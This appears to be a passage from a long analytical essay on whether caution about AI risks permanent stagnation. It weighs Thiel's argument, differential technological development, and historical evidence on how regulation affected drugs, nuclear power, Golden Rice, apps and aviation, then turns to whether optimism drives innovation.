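Thiel later explained how slow progress could become permanent stagnation. In a June 2025 interview, he repeated that progress had slowed since about 1970. *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), a blog post that reproduces much of the interview, reports that he attributed the slowdown to risk-averse institutions and "very legitimate worries" about nuclear and environmental disaster. He feared that society would break down if growth didn't return, because its institutions and middle class depend on the expectation of a better future.

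In the same interview, he compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 percent a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years. He wasn't sure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation, but he called it "the only thing we have." Slowing AI would be especially harmful if it is the only field still advancing, but if it is too small to end the stagnation, slowing it would not be what keeps society stagnant.

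Thiel gave the argument a religious form in a series of lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and in essays written with Sam Wolfe for the journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel expects the Antichrist of Christian prophecy to be a benevolent administrator who promises peace and safety, cites existential risks and builds a worldwide system of regulation. Thiel presents AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky as unwittingly helping to build that system. In the Catholic Herald's (2026) account of the reasoning, people who fear technology stop producing it, rival centers of power then stop renewing themselves, and a single world power takes over.

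The core of the argument doesn't depend on the prophecy. When one country bans a technology, another can adopt it and show what the first is missing. China banned most ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, for instance, while European states continued to explore. A world authority would have no rivals to provide that comparison or force a change of policy, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely. This is the only one of the mechanisms that could make stagnation permanent. It also appeals to a concern that advocates of caution share, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to define existential risk, counts permanent stagnation as one of its forms.

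The argument is weakest on how likely this outcome is. Governments have made many treaties about particular dangers, such as chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without creating a world state. Countries can also withdraw from treaties and often break them. However, a worldwide halt to advanced AI might need unusually strong enforcement. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to track every graphics processor sold, make no exceptions for militaries and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. An institution with those powers would deserve some of Thiel's suspicion. The signatories of the pause letter asked for much less, and a treaty with an expiry date or a right of withdrawal would reduce the danger further.

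Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's religious framing prevents debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with people who regard its supporters as agents of the Antichrist. He also says that Thiel's Antichrist conveniently resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. Like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, this point about motive doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

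### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

The last step in the stagnation argument is that restraint on AI slows progress generally. Bostrom challenged the assumption behind this step in 2002 by proposing differential technological development. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Buterin's d/acc is a similar, more recent idea.

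The strategy is meant to change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is two years away and a reliable defense against it is five years away. If governments delay the capability by two years and extra funding brings the defense forward by two, the defense arrives in three years and the capability in four. Researchers can move from one project to the other, so total investment in technology need not fall, and a society could follow this policy for decades without stagnating.

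Techno-optimists doubt that anyone can choose so well. Wildavsky's claim that safety and harm come from the same objects applies here, as it does to d/acc. Thierer says nobody can accurately predict how people will use new tools. If officials misjudge which technologies are protective, they may slow those technologies along with the dangerous ones. These are good reasons for modesty, but some cases are fairly clear. Better air filters protect against disease and are of little use to an attacker, and methods for detecting deception in an AI model are more useful to people who want to control the model than to people who don't.

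The optimists' stronger reply is that slowing AI would also slow progress in medicine, energy and the defensive technologies themselves, because AI is, as Andreessen sees it, a universal problem solver. The strength of this reply depends on whether those fields need more capable general systems. If biologists can make most of their gains with existing models and specialized tools, a limit on the largest general systems would delay the rest of science only slightly. If they need ever more capable general systems, the same limit would slow progress in many fields at once, and supporters of differential development would have to show that the added safety was worth that loss.

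## Has caution held back other technologies?

Caution has slowed several technologies, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a particular rule. They either project earlier trends forward or compare a regulated country or firm with one that wasn't subject to the rule. With both methods, they can mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of regulation, so each of the famous cases has a rival explanation.

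### New drugs after 1962

The Friedmans based much of their complaint about the FDA on research by the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1962 Congress tightened drug regulation after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe. American companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to prove that it worked, and removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for a decision.

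Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with active ingredients new to the market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the number would have fallen without the 1962 law, he built a model in which companies develop more drugs when the market for medicine grows and fewer when many drugs already exist. Fitted to the years before the law, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he concluded that the law had caused the whole decline. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

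Peltzman's model is fragile because it relies on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, but Peltzman attributed this to market conditions and expected a recovery. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, then the law reduced it to about 16, a fall of 40 percent instead of 61.

Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48 percent fewer from 1966 to 1971. A worldwide shortage of promising compounds, or general alarm about thalidomide, should have reduced British introductions too, so the law probably did cut the supply of new drugs substantially. But his 5 to 10 percent figure leaves out drug safety, including any injuries the law may have prevented.

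Later research helps separate the harm done by the FDA's standard of proof from the harm done by slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so part of the earlier loss came from a shortage of staff rather than the demand for proof.

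*Peltzman Revisited* examines two more recent episodes. Easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. The generic drug episode complicates the argument that caution leads to stagnation. In the model, easier entry also discouraged innovation because it reduced what inventors could expect to earn, although consumers still gained overall.

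### Why reactors became so expensive

Writers such as Thiel and Hall often cite nuclear power, and the basic facts support them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Most technologies get cheaper with experience, but reactors became more expensive even when companies repeated a standard design. For three of the four designs examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

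Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase. A government cost database from 1988 listed many causes, including new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, repeated rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale. It gave no breakdown of how much each one contributed, so the 72 percent cannot be treated as the cost of safety regulation.

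Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one component in detail, the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed roughly 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site, about another 30 percent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 percent to a general worsening of construction work. In a survey of workers at six plants, 27 percent of unproductive time came from missing materials and tools, a problem that had little to do with safety.

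The 30 percent figure may not apply to the whole plant, because direct spending on the containment building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost. Some of the redesign also served safety. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, switched to a cooling system that depends less on human operators, and the new design required a steel shell five times as thick. If this redesign is counted, safety probably accounts for more than 30 percent of the increase, though bad management would have raised costs even without the safety changes.

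Experience in other countries also makes it hard to blame safety rules as such. China, Japan and South Korea regulate reactor safety too, yet since 1990 they have built reactors faster than the world median. One study found that Japanese construction costs were stable from 1980 to 2011, although independent cost data from these three countries are scarce. American builders had a more specific problem. Requirements kept changing after construction had begun, so crews had to redo finished work.

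### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

Regulators approved American nuclear reactors but made them expensive, while no country had approved Golden Rice for commercial farming by 2014, 14 years after scientists announced it. The rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that the delay in approving Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. They used a "real options" model, which treats waiting as valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and more information may arrive. For waiting to make sense under this model, the Indian government would have had to believe the rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year. Wesseler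 and Zilberman inferred this figure from the government's behavior rather than measuring actual losses, and treated it as an indication of how much power the rice's opponents had.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready to plant. The original version contained little beta-carotene, and developers announced a much richer one only in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that local farmers wanted. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and development, argued in 2016 that the rice was still not ready because test varieties yielded less than ordinary rice. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, replied to this kind of criticism by pointing out that regulation had also slowed the breeding, since researchers needed permission for field trials that conventional breeders could run without it.

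Both explanations are probably partly right, so caution caused some but not all of the 1.4 million lost years. The uncertainty continued even after approval. The Philippines permitted commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permission in 2024.

### Small firms and fixed costs

Two studies test the claim that rules keep out newcomers and stop small firms from growing. The first concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and launches fell by 47.2 percent.

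The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so people lost little at first. The greater loss would come from apps that nobody launched. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as launches overall. Janßen and colleagues calculated that the drop in launches would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent. This estimate comes from a model and falls to about 13 percent if people can replace one app with another much more easily than the model assumes.

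The law may not have caused all of this. Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that they had no unaffected group for comparison, because apps from countries such as India and Japan left the store at similar rates to European ones. Kollnig and Binns (2022) proposed in *Response* that Google had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it began removing old ones in 2018. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day that March, well before the privacy law applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

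This criticism seriously weakens the claim about existing apps. It weakens the claim about new ones less, because launches in Apple's store also roughly halved. That comparison isn't decisive, since Apple had tightened its own rules against apps made from templates in 2017. The most direct evidence is Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but its results suggest a real effect much smaller than a halving.

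The second study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, makes a better comparison, between French firms with just under and just over 50 employees. Labor law becomes much more demanding at that threshold. A firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. When export markets grew, most firms innovated more, but those just under 50 employees responded much less. They seem to have avoided innovation because success would have pushed them over the threshold.

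Aghion and colleagues estimated that the labor law reduces innovation across the French economy by 5.7 percent and lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. This is stagnation in the strict sense, but a mild case, since living standards after 50 years would be about 5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The law discouraged only minor inventions. The number of radical patents did not fall, and firms that innovated at all seem to have aimed for a success large enough to carry them well past the threshold. This matters because the stagnation argument is mainly about lost breakthroughs. The law protects workers and has little to do with risky technology, so the study is evidence about thresholds and fixed costs, not precaution.

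### Industries that grew under strict rules

Commercial aviation became one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world and one of the most successful. The statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019. American aircraft makers had themselves asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s, partly because people were too frightened to buy tickets.

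Aviation's growth had other causes, including jet engines, rising incomes and the end of fare controls in the United States, so it doesn't prove that safety rules made the industry grow. It does show that strict rules don't always stifle an industry. Aviation regulators also avoided a problem that Short identified, the tendency of organizations to hide their mistakes. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to a system run by NASA. Airlines can therefore learn from one another's failures without needing as many crashes.

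Aviation also provides evidence that caution can hold a technology back. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil supersonic flight over American land because of sonic booms. The rule banned the speed instead of limiting the noise, so a company that built a quieter supersonic aircraft still could not have flown it at supersonic speed over land. The prohibition was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. High fuel costs would have hurt supersonic travel anyway, but the rule removed a reason to make the aircraft quieter.

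Economists have also studied whether regulation can instead stimulate invention. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to notice waste they had overlooked, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. Paul Lanoie and colleagues tested this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, in 2011 with data from about 4,200 industrial facilities in seven wealthy countries. Facilities under stricter environmental policy did more environmental research, which improved their business results, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules.

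The EU's carbon market produced a similar result. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared firms inside the system with similar firms outside it, and estimated in 2016 that it had increased low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10 percent. Patenting in other fields didn't fall. The EU put a price on a harm and let firms decide how to reduce it, which is close to what Bostrom and Buterin hope to achieve with their proposals to speed up protective technologies. But the carbon market worked partly because emissions are easy to measure, and nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

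### Technologies stopped by accidents

Proponents of the stagnation argument tend to overlook that caution is often a reaction to failure. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American companies stopped starting new reactors for many years. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour at nuclear sites fell abruptly between 1979 and 1980. The accident made the industry's position much worse, but it doesn't explain the whole decline, since costs were already rising and utilities had begun canceling orders in the mid-1970s.

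In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that the researchers had broken the trial's safety rules, and the FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials. Investors and patients lost confidence in the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

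Here too, part of the delay has another explanation. Gene therapists use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and the early viruses were not good enough. Several children in a French trial developed leukemia in the early 2000s because the inserted genes activated others that cause cancer. Researchers would have needed years to develop safer viruses even if Gelsinger had lived.

The response to an accident can also do more harm than the accident. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that people then used less heating, and estimated that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Techno-optimists can cite this as evidence that overreaction can do harm, though advocates of caution can answer that there would have been no overreaction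 without the accident.

These cases suggest that policymakers should compare a cautious program with a fast one that a disaster may interrupt. Suppose safety work delays a technology by two years but reduces the chance of a 15-year stoppage from 30 percent to 10 percent. The work then prevents an average of three years of stoppage, which is more than the two-year delay, so on average caution brings the technology forward. If the reduction in risk were small enough, the delay would not be worthwhile on these grounds. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI, and we can't estimate them from the historical cases, because people are more likely to remember technologies that accidents stopped than those that recovered quickly.

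### Are ideas simply getting harder to find?

A larger challenge to the stagnation argument comes from economists who think progress would have slowed without any additional regulation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues treated growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity means the growth that each researcher generates. If it falls by half, a country needs twice as many researchers to grow at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen greatly in several industries while research productivity had fallen. Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, but by the time of the study the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as it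 had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

Chip makers never had to get a regulator's approval for a new design. If productivity fell that far in such a lightly regulated industry, regulation can't be the general explanation. The decline also goes back to the 1930s, well before the expansion of safety and environmental rules that Hall and Thiel blame.

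Regulation could still explain part of the measured decline in research productivity. A pharmaceutical company that hires scientists to satisfy the FDA will appear to have less productive researchers, even if good ideas are no rarer. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They listed increasingly cautious regulators among the causes, along with others such as the difficulty of improving on existing medicines that are cheap and effective. The decline started before the 1962 law and continued after the reforms of 1992, so regulation probably made it worse but didn't start it.

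Bentley Coffey and colleagues used a database of how often words such as "shall" and "must" appear in federal rules, and estimated that the accumulation of rules since 1980 had reduced American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. If this is right, the effect is eight times the size of the one Aghion and colleagues found for the French threshold. But counting words doesn't distinguish a trivial rule from an expensive one, and the estimate omits benefits such as cleaner air that don't appear in economic output.

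Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used the same database to examine whether regulation explained the decline in new American businesses. They found that the decline was no worse in heavily regulated industries. Tabarrok, a prominent critic of the FDA, would have had little reason to welcome this result. Federal regulation is therefore a doubtful explanation for the overall decline in American economic dynamism, though it may still matter a great deal in some industries, such as drugs and nuclear power.

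Bloom's finding also gives techno-optimists a new argument. If each researcher achieves less over time, and the supply of human researchers can't keep doubling, growth will eventually slow unless machines do some of the research. Restricting AI would then do more harm than restricting most earlier technologies, even if regulation played no part in the slowdown so far.

### What the evidence on AI shows so far

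Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded. This created the first natural experiment. Researchers compared Italian programmers with similar people elsewhere, using public activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. This figure covered only releases of finished software, which are rare, and they found no significant change in the developers' total activity.

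A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something during the first two business days of the ban. One explanation is that beginners had been losing time on faulty ChatGPT code that they couldn't easily recognize or repair.

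*Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with a matched group in other countries and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. The difference disappeared once the ban ended. The results conflict partly because the researchers used different samples and measures of output. The 50 percent estimate has been withdrawn.

None of the three studies found lasting harm, but Italy's ban was a weak test. It lasted about four weeks, many Italians evaded it with software that hid their location, and programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant. AI systems were also much less capable in 2023, so losing them now would probably disrupt more work. Above all, the ban blocked access to a finished product, whereas a pause would slow the development of new models, which the ban did not do.

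European users have also received several AI products late. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and Meta's assistant reached Europe about a year and a half after its American release. The companies blamed privacy and competition law, not AI safety rules, and a company that wants weaker laws has an incentive to exaggerate their effect. The delays were real, but a constant lag of a few months is not stagnation.

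A fall in investment would be more serious because it could reduce the number of future products. Jian Jia and colleagues found in 2021 that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, investors put less money into young European technology firms relative to American ones. The GDPR is the closest available precedent for AI regulation. The EU's AI Act is too new for a good similar study, since lawmakers postponed many of its requirements before they took effect.

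Simple comparisons between regions don't show whether caution has held back AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, where the EU's AI Act does not apply. Market size and the supply of venture capital must explain much of the difference, and European countries lack the American advantages in both.

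### Which rules cause a lasting slowdown

A rule is most likely to slow progress for a long time if companies must satisfy it again for every new product and can't tell in advance what will satisfy it. American drug companies had to prove that each new drug was effective, with no deadline for the FDA's answer. Nuclear builders faced requirements that changed during construction. Golden Rice's developers spent years producing evidence for governments that had not committed to how much would be enough. Aircraft makers also need approval for each new model, but they work to detailed standards that regulators revise in response to known accidents. A slow approval process is also easier to fix than a vague standard, as the faster drug reviews after 1992 showed.

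Whether a rule rewards success also matters. French firms avoided growth because crossing a size threshold sharply raised their costs, and supersonic aircraft makers had nothing to gain from reducing noise. The European carbon market rewarded every reduction in emissions, and firms responded by inventing more.

Proposals for AI differ greatly by these criteria. The disclosures Clark wants raise few concerns. The pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence are more worrying, because neither specifies what evidence would be enough to end the delay. Their supporters could make an indefinite delay less likely by proposing specific tests and deadlines for regulators. But if researchers don't yet know how to test whether a superintelligence is safe, regulators can't give developers a clear standard, so some uncertainty is unavoidable.

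AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that affect the cost of regulation. Software is much cheaper to change than a half-finished reactor, so new requirements should cause less rework, and the largest AI companies can easily afford to comply. But a rule on general-purpose AI could affect many industries at once, while the 1962 law affected only medicine. The historical cost estimates could therefore be too high for an individual AI company and too low for the whole economy.

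Comparisons with earlier technologies are least useful for judging the benefits of caution. Researchers could study failures of drugs, aircraft and reactors because they had already happened and had harmed a limited number of people. There is no such record for loss of control over AI, which advocates of caution fear most, so a rule that looks wasteful by the standards of drug regulation could still be justified for frontier AI.

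## Does optimism speed up progress?

Techno-optimists claim both that hope drives progress and that caution holds it back, and the two claims need separate evidence. A government could repeal every rule on AI and still find few people wanting to invest in it, while pessimists can invent a great deal if the rewards are high enough. Hope might speed up progress by helping interdependent firms coordinate, drawing money into risky experiments, or encouraging more people to become inventors.

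### Expectations that coordinate an industry

Sociologists of expectations study how beliefs about the future affect the development of technology. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued that these beliefs matter most before a product reaches the market, when its value is unproven and its developers still need investors.

Expectations also matter when several firms must invest at the same time. Suppose a new chip requires a new machine, a new material and new design software, each from a different supplier, and a supplier loses its investment if either of the others fails to deliver. A supplier that gives each of the others a 50 percent chance of delivering sees only a 25 percent chance that both will, and will probably stay out. If a timetable that everyone trusts raises each chance to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to 81 percent, and investing looks sensible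 to all three suppliers even though none has become better at engineering.

Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore extrapolated from a graph with five points and was thinking mainly about costs. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin too many chips. As manufacturing improved, the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component rose.

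Moore's law began as a forecast and later became a target. According to the sociologists Cornelis Disco and Barend van der Meulen, it held so well because companies, scientists and governments judged their work against the predicted values and tried to reach them, which the technical process of making chips can't explain by itself. Moore came to the same view, saying that the law had almost driven the industry instead of just recording its progress (van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). This was partly deliberate. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore used the law to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel relied on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law to them and set up industry roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of innovation.

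Moore's law looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two, which cut the predicted growth in the number of components over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. He also expected the slowdown to arrive gradually by 1980, because he was counting on a new type of memory chip. That chip failed because natural background radiation disrupted it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick concludes that "Moore's law" is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Belief in the law probably helped firms keep pace with each other, but it couldn't make them advance faster than engineering allowed.

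Confidence in Moore's law didn't make improving chips easier. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density came to require far more researchers. That confidence may have persuaded companies to hire them, which would be a real but expensive contribution to progress.

Expectations can coordinate people without being hopeful. Mollick thinks foreign competition helped lead the industry to accept Moore's law as fact, so American firms' fear of their rivals probably contributed. A widely shared forecast of danger could similarly persuade firms to invest in security or in tools for testing AI models, because each could expect to find customers and partners. The sociology of expectations therefore supports techno-optimists only in part, since it suggests that shared, specific forecasts are useful whether or not they are optimistic.

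### Bubbles that pay for experiments

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in *Boom* (2024), arguing that financial bubbles can end stagnation. They think modern societies have become too averse to risk and that bubbles temporarily overcome this. Investors afraid of missing out fund many experiments at once, and talented people leave secure jobs because they expect others to do the same. Hobart and Huber expect lasting benefits when investors bet that the future will be very different from the past, as with the internet, but not when they bet that a familiar trend will continue, as with American house prices before 2008.

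Excessive optimism could help for a sound economic reason. Innovators keep only a small share of the value they create, as Nordhaus found, so investors who calculate correctly will reject some projects that would benefit society. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of creating $500 million of value, of which the investor would keep a tenth. The expected benefit to society is $50 million, but the investor expects only $5 million and refuses. An investor who wrongly believes the chance is three in ten expects $15 million and pays for the project. Her overestimate makes up for the fact that most of the benefit goes to other people. A research subsidy could achieve the same result without investors misjudging the odds.

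Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found some evidence for the mechanism in 2013. They compared American startups that received their first venture capital when investors were enthusiastic with startups funded in quieter periods. Those funded in enthusiastic periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public had higher valuations and more patents, and other inventors cited their patents more often. In enthusiastic periods, investors seem to have backed riskier and more original companies, not just worse ones.

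Hobart and Huber's historical cases are less convincing as evidence for optimism. They include the Manhattan Project, which the American government funded out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which it funded out of fear of falling behind the Soviet Union. Choosing famous successes also leaves out the bubbles that produced little. A fair test would count every bubble and compare what they produced with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

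### A culture that believes in improvement

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr traced the Industrial Revolution to the idea that people could use knowledge of nature to improve human life. Francis Bacon and later Isaac Newton's admirers promoted this idea, European scholars spread it by letter and in print, and Britain had enough skilled craftsmen to act on it. *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth* summarizes Mokyr's view that these changes came before industrialization and made the inventions in textiles, steam and iron possible.

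Mokyr relied mostly on the writings of leading thinkers, which left open whether the belief reached anyone else. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for it in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. An earlier draft by Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2024), with 173,031 works, sets out the method. A computer program first grouped words that often occur in the same books into 60 topics. The researchers used the topics to measure how far each book's vocabulary belonged to science, religion or political economy. They then gave each book a progress score:

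progress score = number of progress words ÷ total number of words

The progress words were "progress," "advance," "improvement," "rise," "stride," "amelioration" and "betterment," along with related forms. The researchers identified books that dealt with industry by counting terms from the indexes of a Victorian handbook of machinery.

They found that books combining the vocabularies of science and political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. From the eighteenth century, books with more industrial vocabulary were also more progress-oriented, especially if they combined it with the vocabularies of science and political economy. Purely scientific books stayed roughly neutral. This fits Mokyr's theory fairly well, because he expected belief in progress to matter most where science was applied to practical work.

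The method is crude in places. Of the 16 famous works the researchers classified, Newton's *Principia* had the most religious vocabulary. "Rise" and "advance" may also refer to prices or steam pressure, which would raise the scores of economic and industrial books even if they expressed no belief in progress. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with a word list from a 1708 dictionary, which gave similar results.

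Timing is a bigger problem. The draft dated the separation of scientific from religious language to the late seventeenth century, well before industrialization. The published version, which used a larger sample, dates it to the middle of the eighteenth, when industrialization was starting. If the cultural and economic changes happened at nearly the same time, it is harder to tell which caused the other. People may have written more about improvement because they could see canals and engines being built. Almelhem and colleagues state that their regressions don't establish causation. Rival explanations of why Britain industrialized first include Robert Allen's argument that high wages and cheap coal made labor-saving machines profitable there.

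Because progress words might simply reflect a more cheerful style of writing, the researchers repeated the analysis with words for optimism in general and found nearly the reverse pattern. This matters for techno-optimism because, even if the study supports Mokyr, it supports a belief that people can improve things through practical knowledge rather than a general expectation that all will be well.

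The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch applied the finding to the present in *Western society is shifting away from a culture of progress*. He warned that Western countries are moving from progress towards caution and called this a big mistake. He credits the drive for progress with modern medicine, plentiful food and large reductions in poverty. Western growth has slowed since the 1960s, as his account would predict, but slower growth could also have made people gloomier. Word counts can't show which explanation is right for the twentieth century, just as they can't for the eighteenth.

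Optimism could also affect growth through the people who start companies. The investment newsletter *when optimism becomes a dirty word* discusses evidence that a more optimistic public mood precedes higher economic output, with much smaller effects on employment and consumption. Its writer suspects that optimism raises productivity by encouraging overconfident people to start businesses, but admits he can't prove it.

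### Hope that depends on action

In *Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher asked whether techno-optimism can be justified. He defined it as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. To defend this view, an optimist needs a standard of good and bad, evidence that good does or will prevail by that standard, and a reason to credit technology for it.

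Critics of the argument can object that people disagree about values, and that they may get used to improvements so quickly that they feel no better off. Growth may also use up the resources it depends on. Optimists may be reasoning wishfully, or forgetting that technology rarely solves a problem without good institutions. Danaher thought these objections, together with the difficulty of predicting what technology will do, defeated the strong forms of techno-optimism. Andreessen's confidence that people will always master their tools looks like one of those strong forms.

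Danaher defended a modest version of techno-optimism, in which people are justified in hoping for a good outcome if they can make it more likely by acting together. Similarly, optimism helps a patient recovering from surgery if she believes that she can walk again by doing her exercises, and therefore does them. It doesn't help her if she believes that she will walk again whatever happens, and therefore skips them.

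This distinction explains why belief in Moore's law was productive. Chip makers used the forecast to decide what to build next, and did not think that chips would improve by themselves. The distinction also makes modest techno-optimism compatible with safety-focused caution. A researcher who works on AI alignment because she thinks the problem is solvable is an optimist in Danaher's sense, and so is a diplomat who thinks countries can agree on limits. Such an optimist could still oppose a pause, but would need to argue that acting now makes a good outcome more likely than waiting would.

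### When hopes run ahead of results

Optimism can also reduce growth. In a 2022 paper, Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems studied the economic forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country's own circumstances affect both its forecast and what happens next, so comparing countries with high and low forecasts would prove little. They instead used the fact that some of the IMF officials who lead work on particular countries are consistently more optimistic than others, and that the IMF moves these officials between countries. A country that happens to get an optimistic official receives more optimistic forecasts for reasons that have little to do with its economy.

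"On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism" found that overly optimistic national growth forecasts made later recessions and budget problems more likely, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on more debt. This is some of the best evidence on the subject because it comes close to separating the effect of optimism from the effects of whatever caused it. However, the study doesn't examine optimism about particular technologies, and borrowing for new technology might pay off even when borrowing for ordinary spending doesn't. The result is most relevant to AI when companies borrow to build data centers, because they must repay the loans even if the revenue arrives late.

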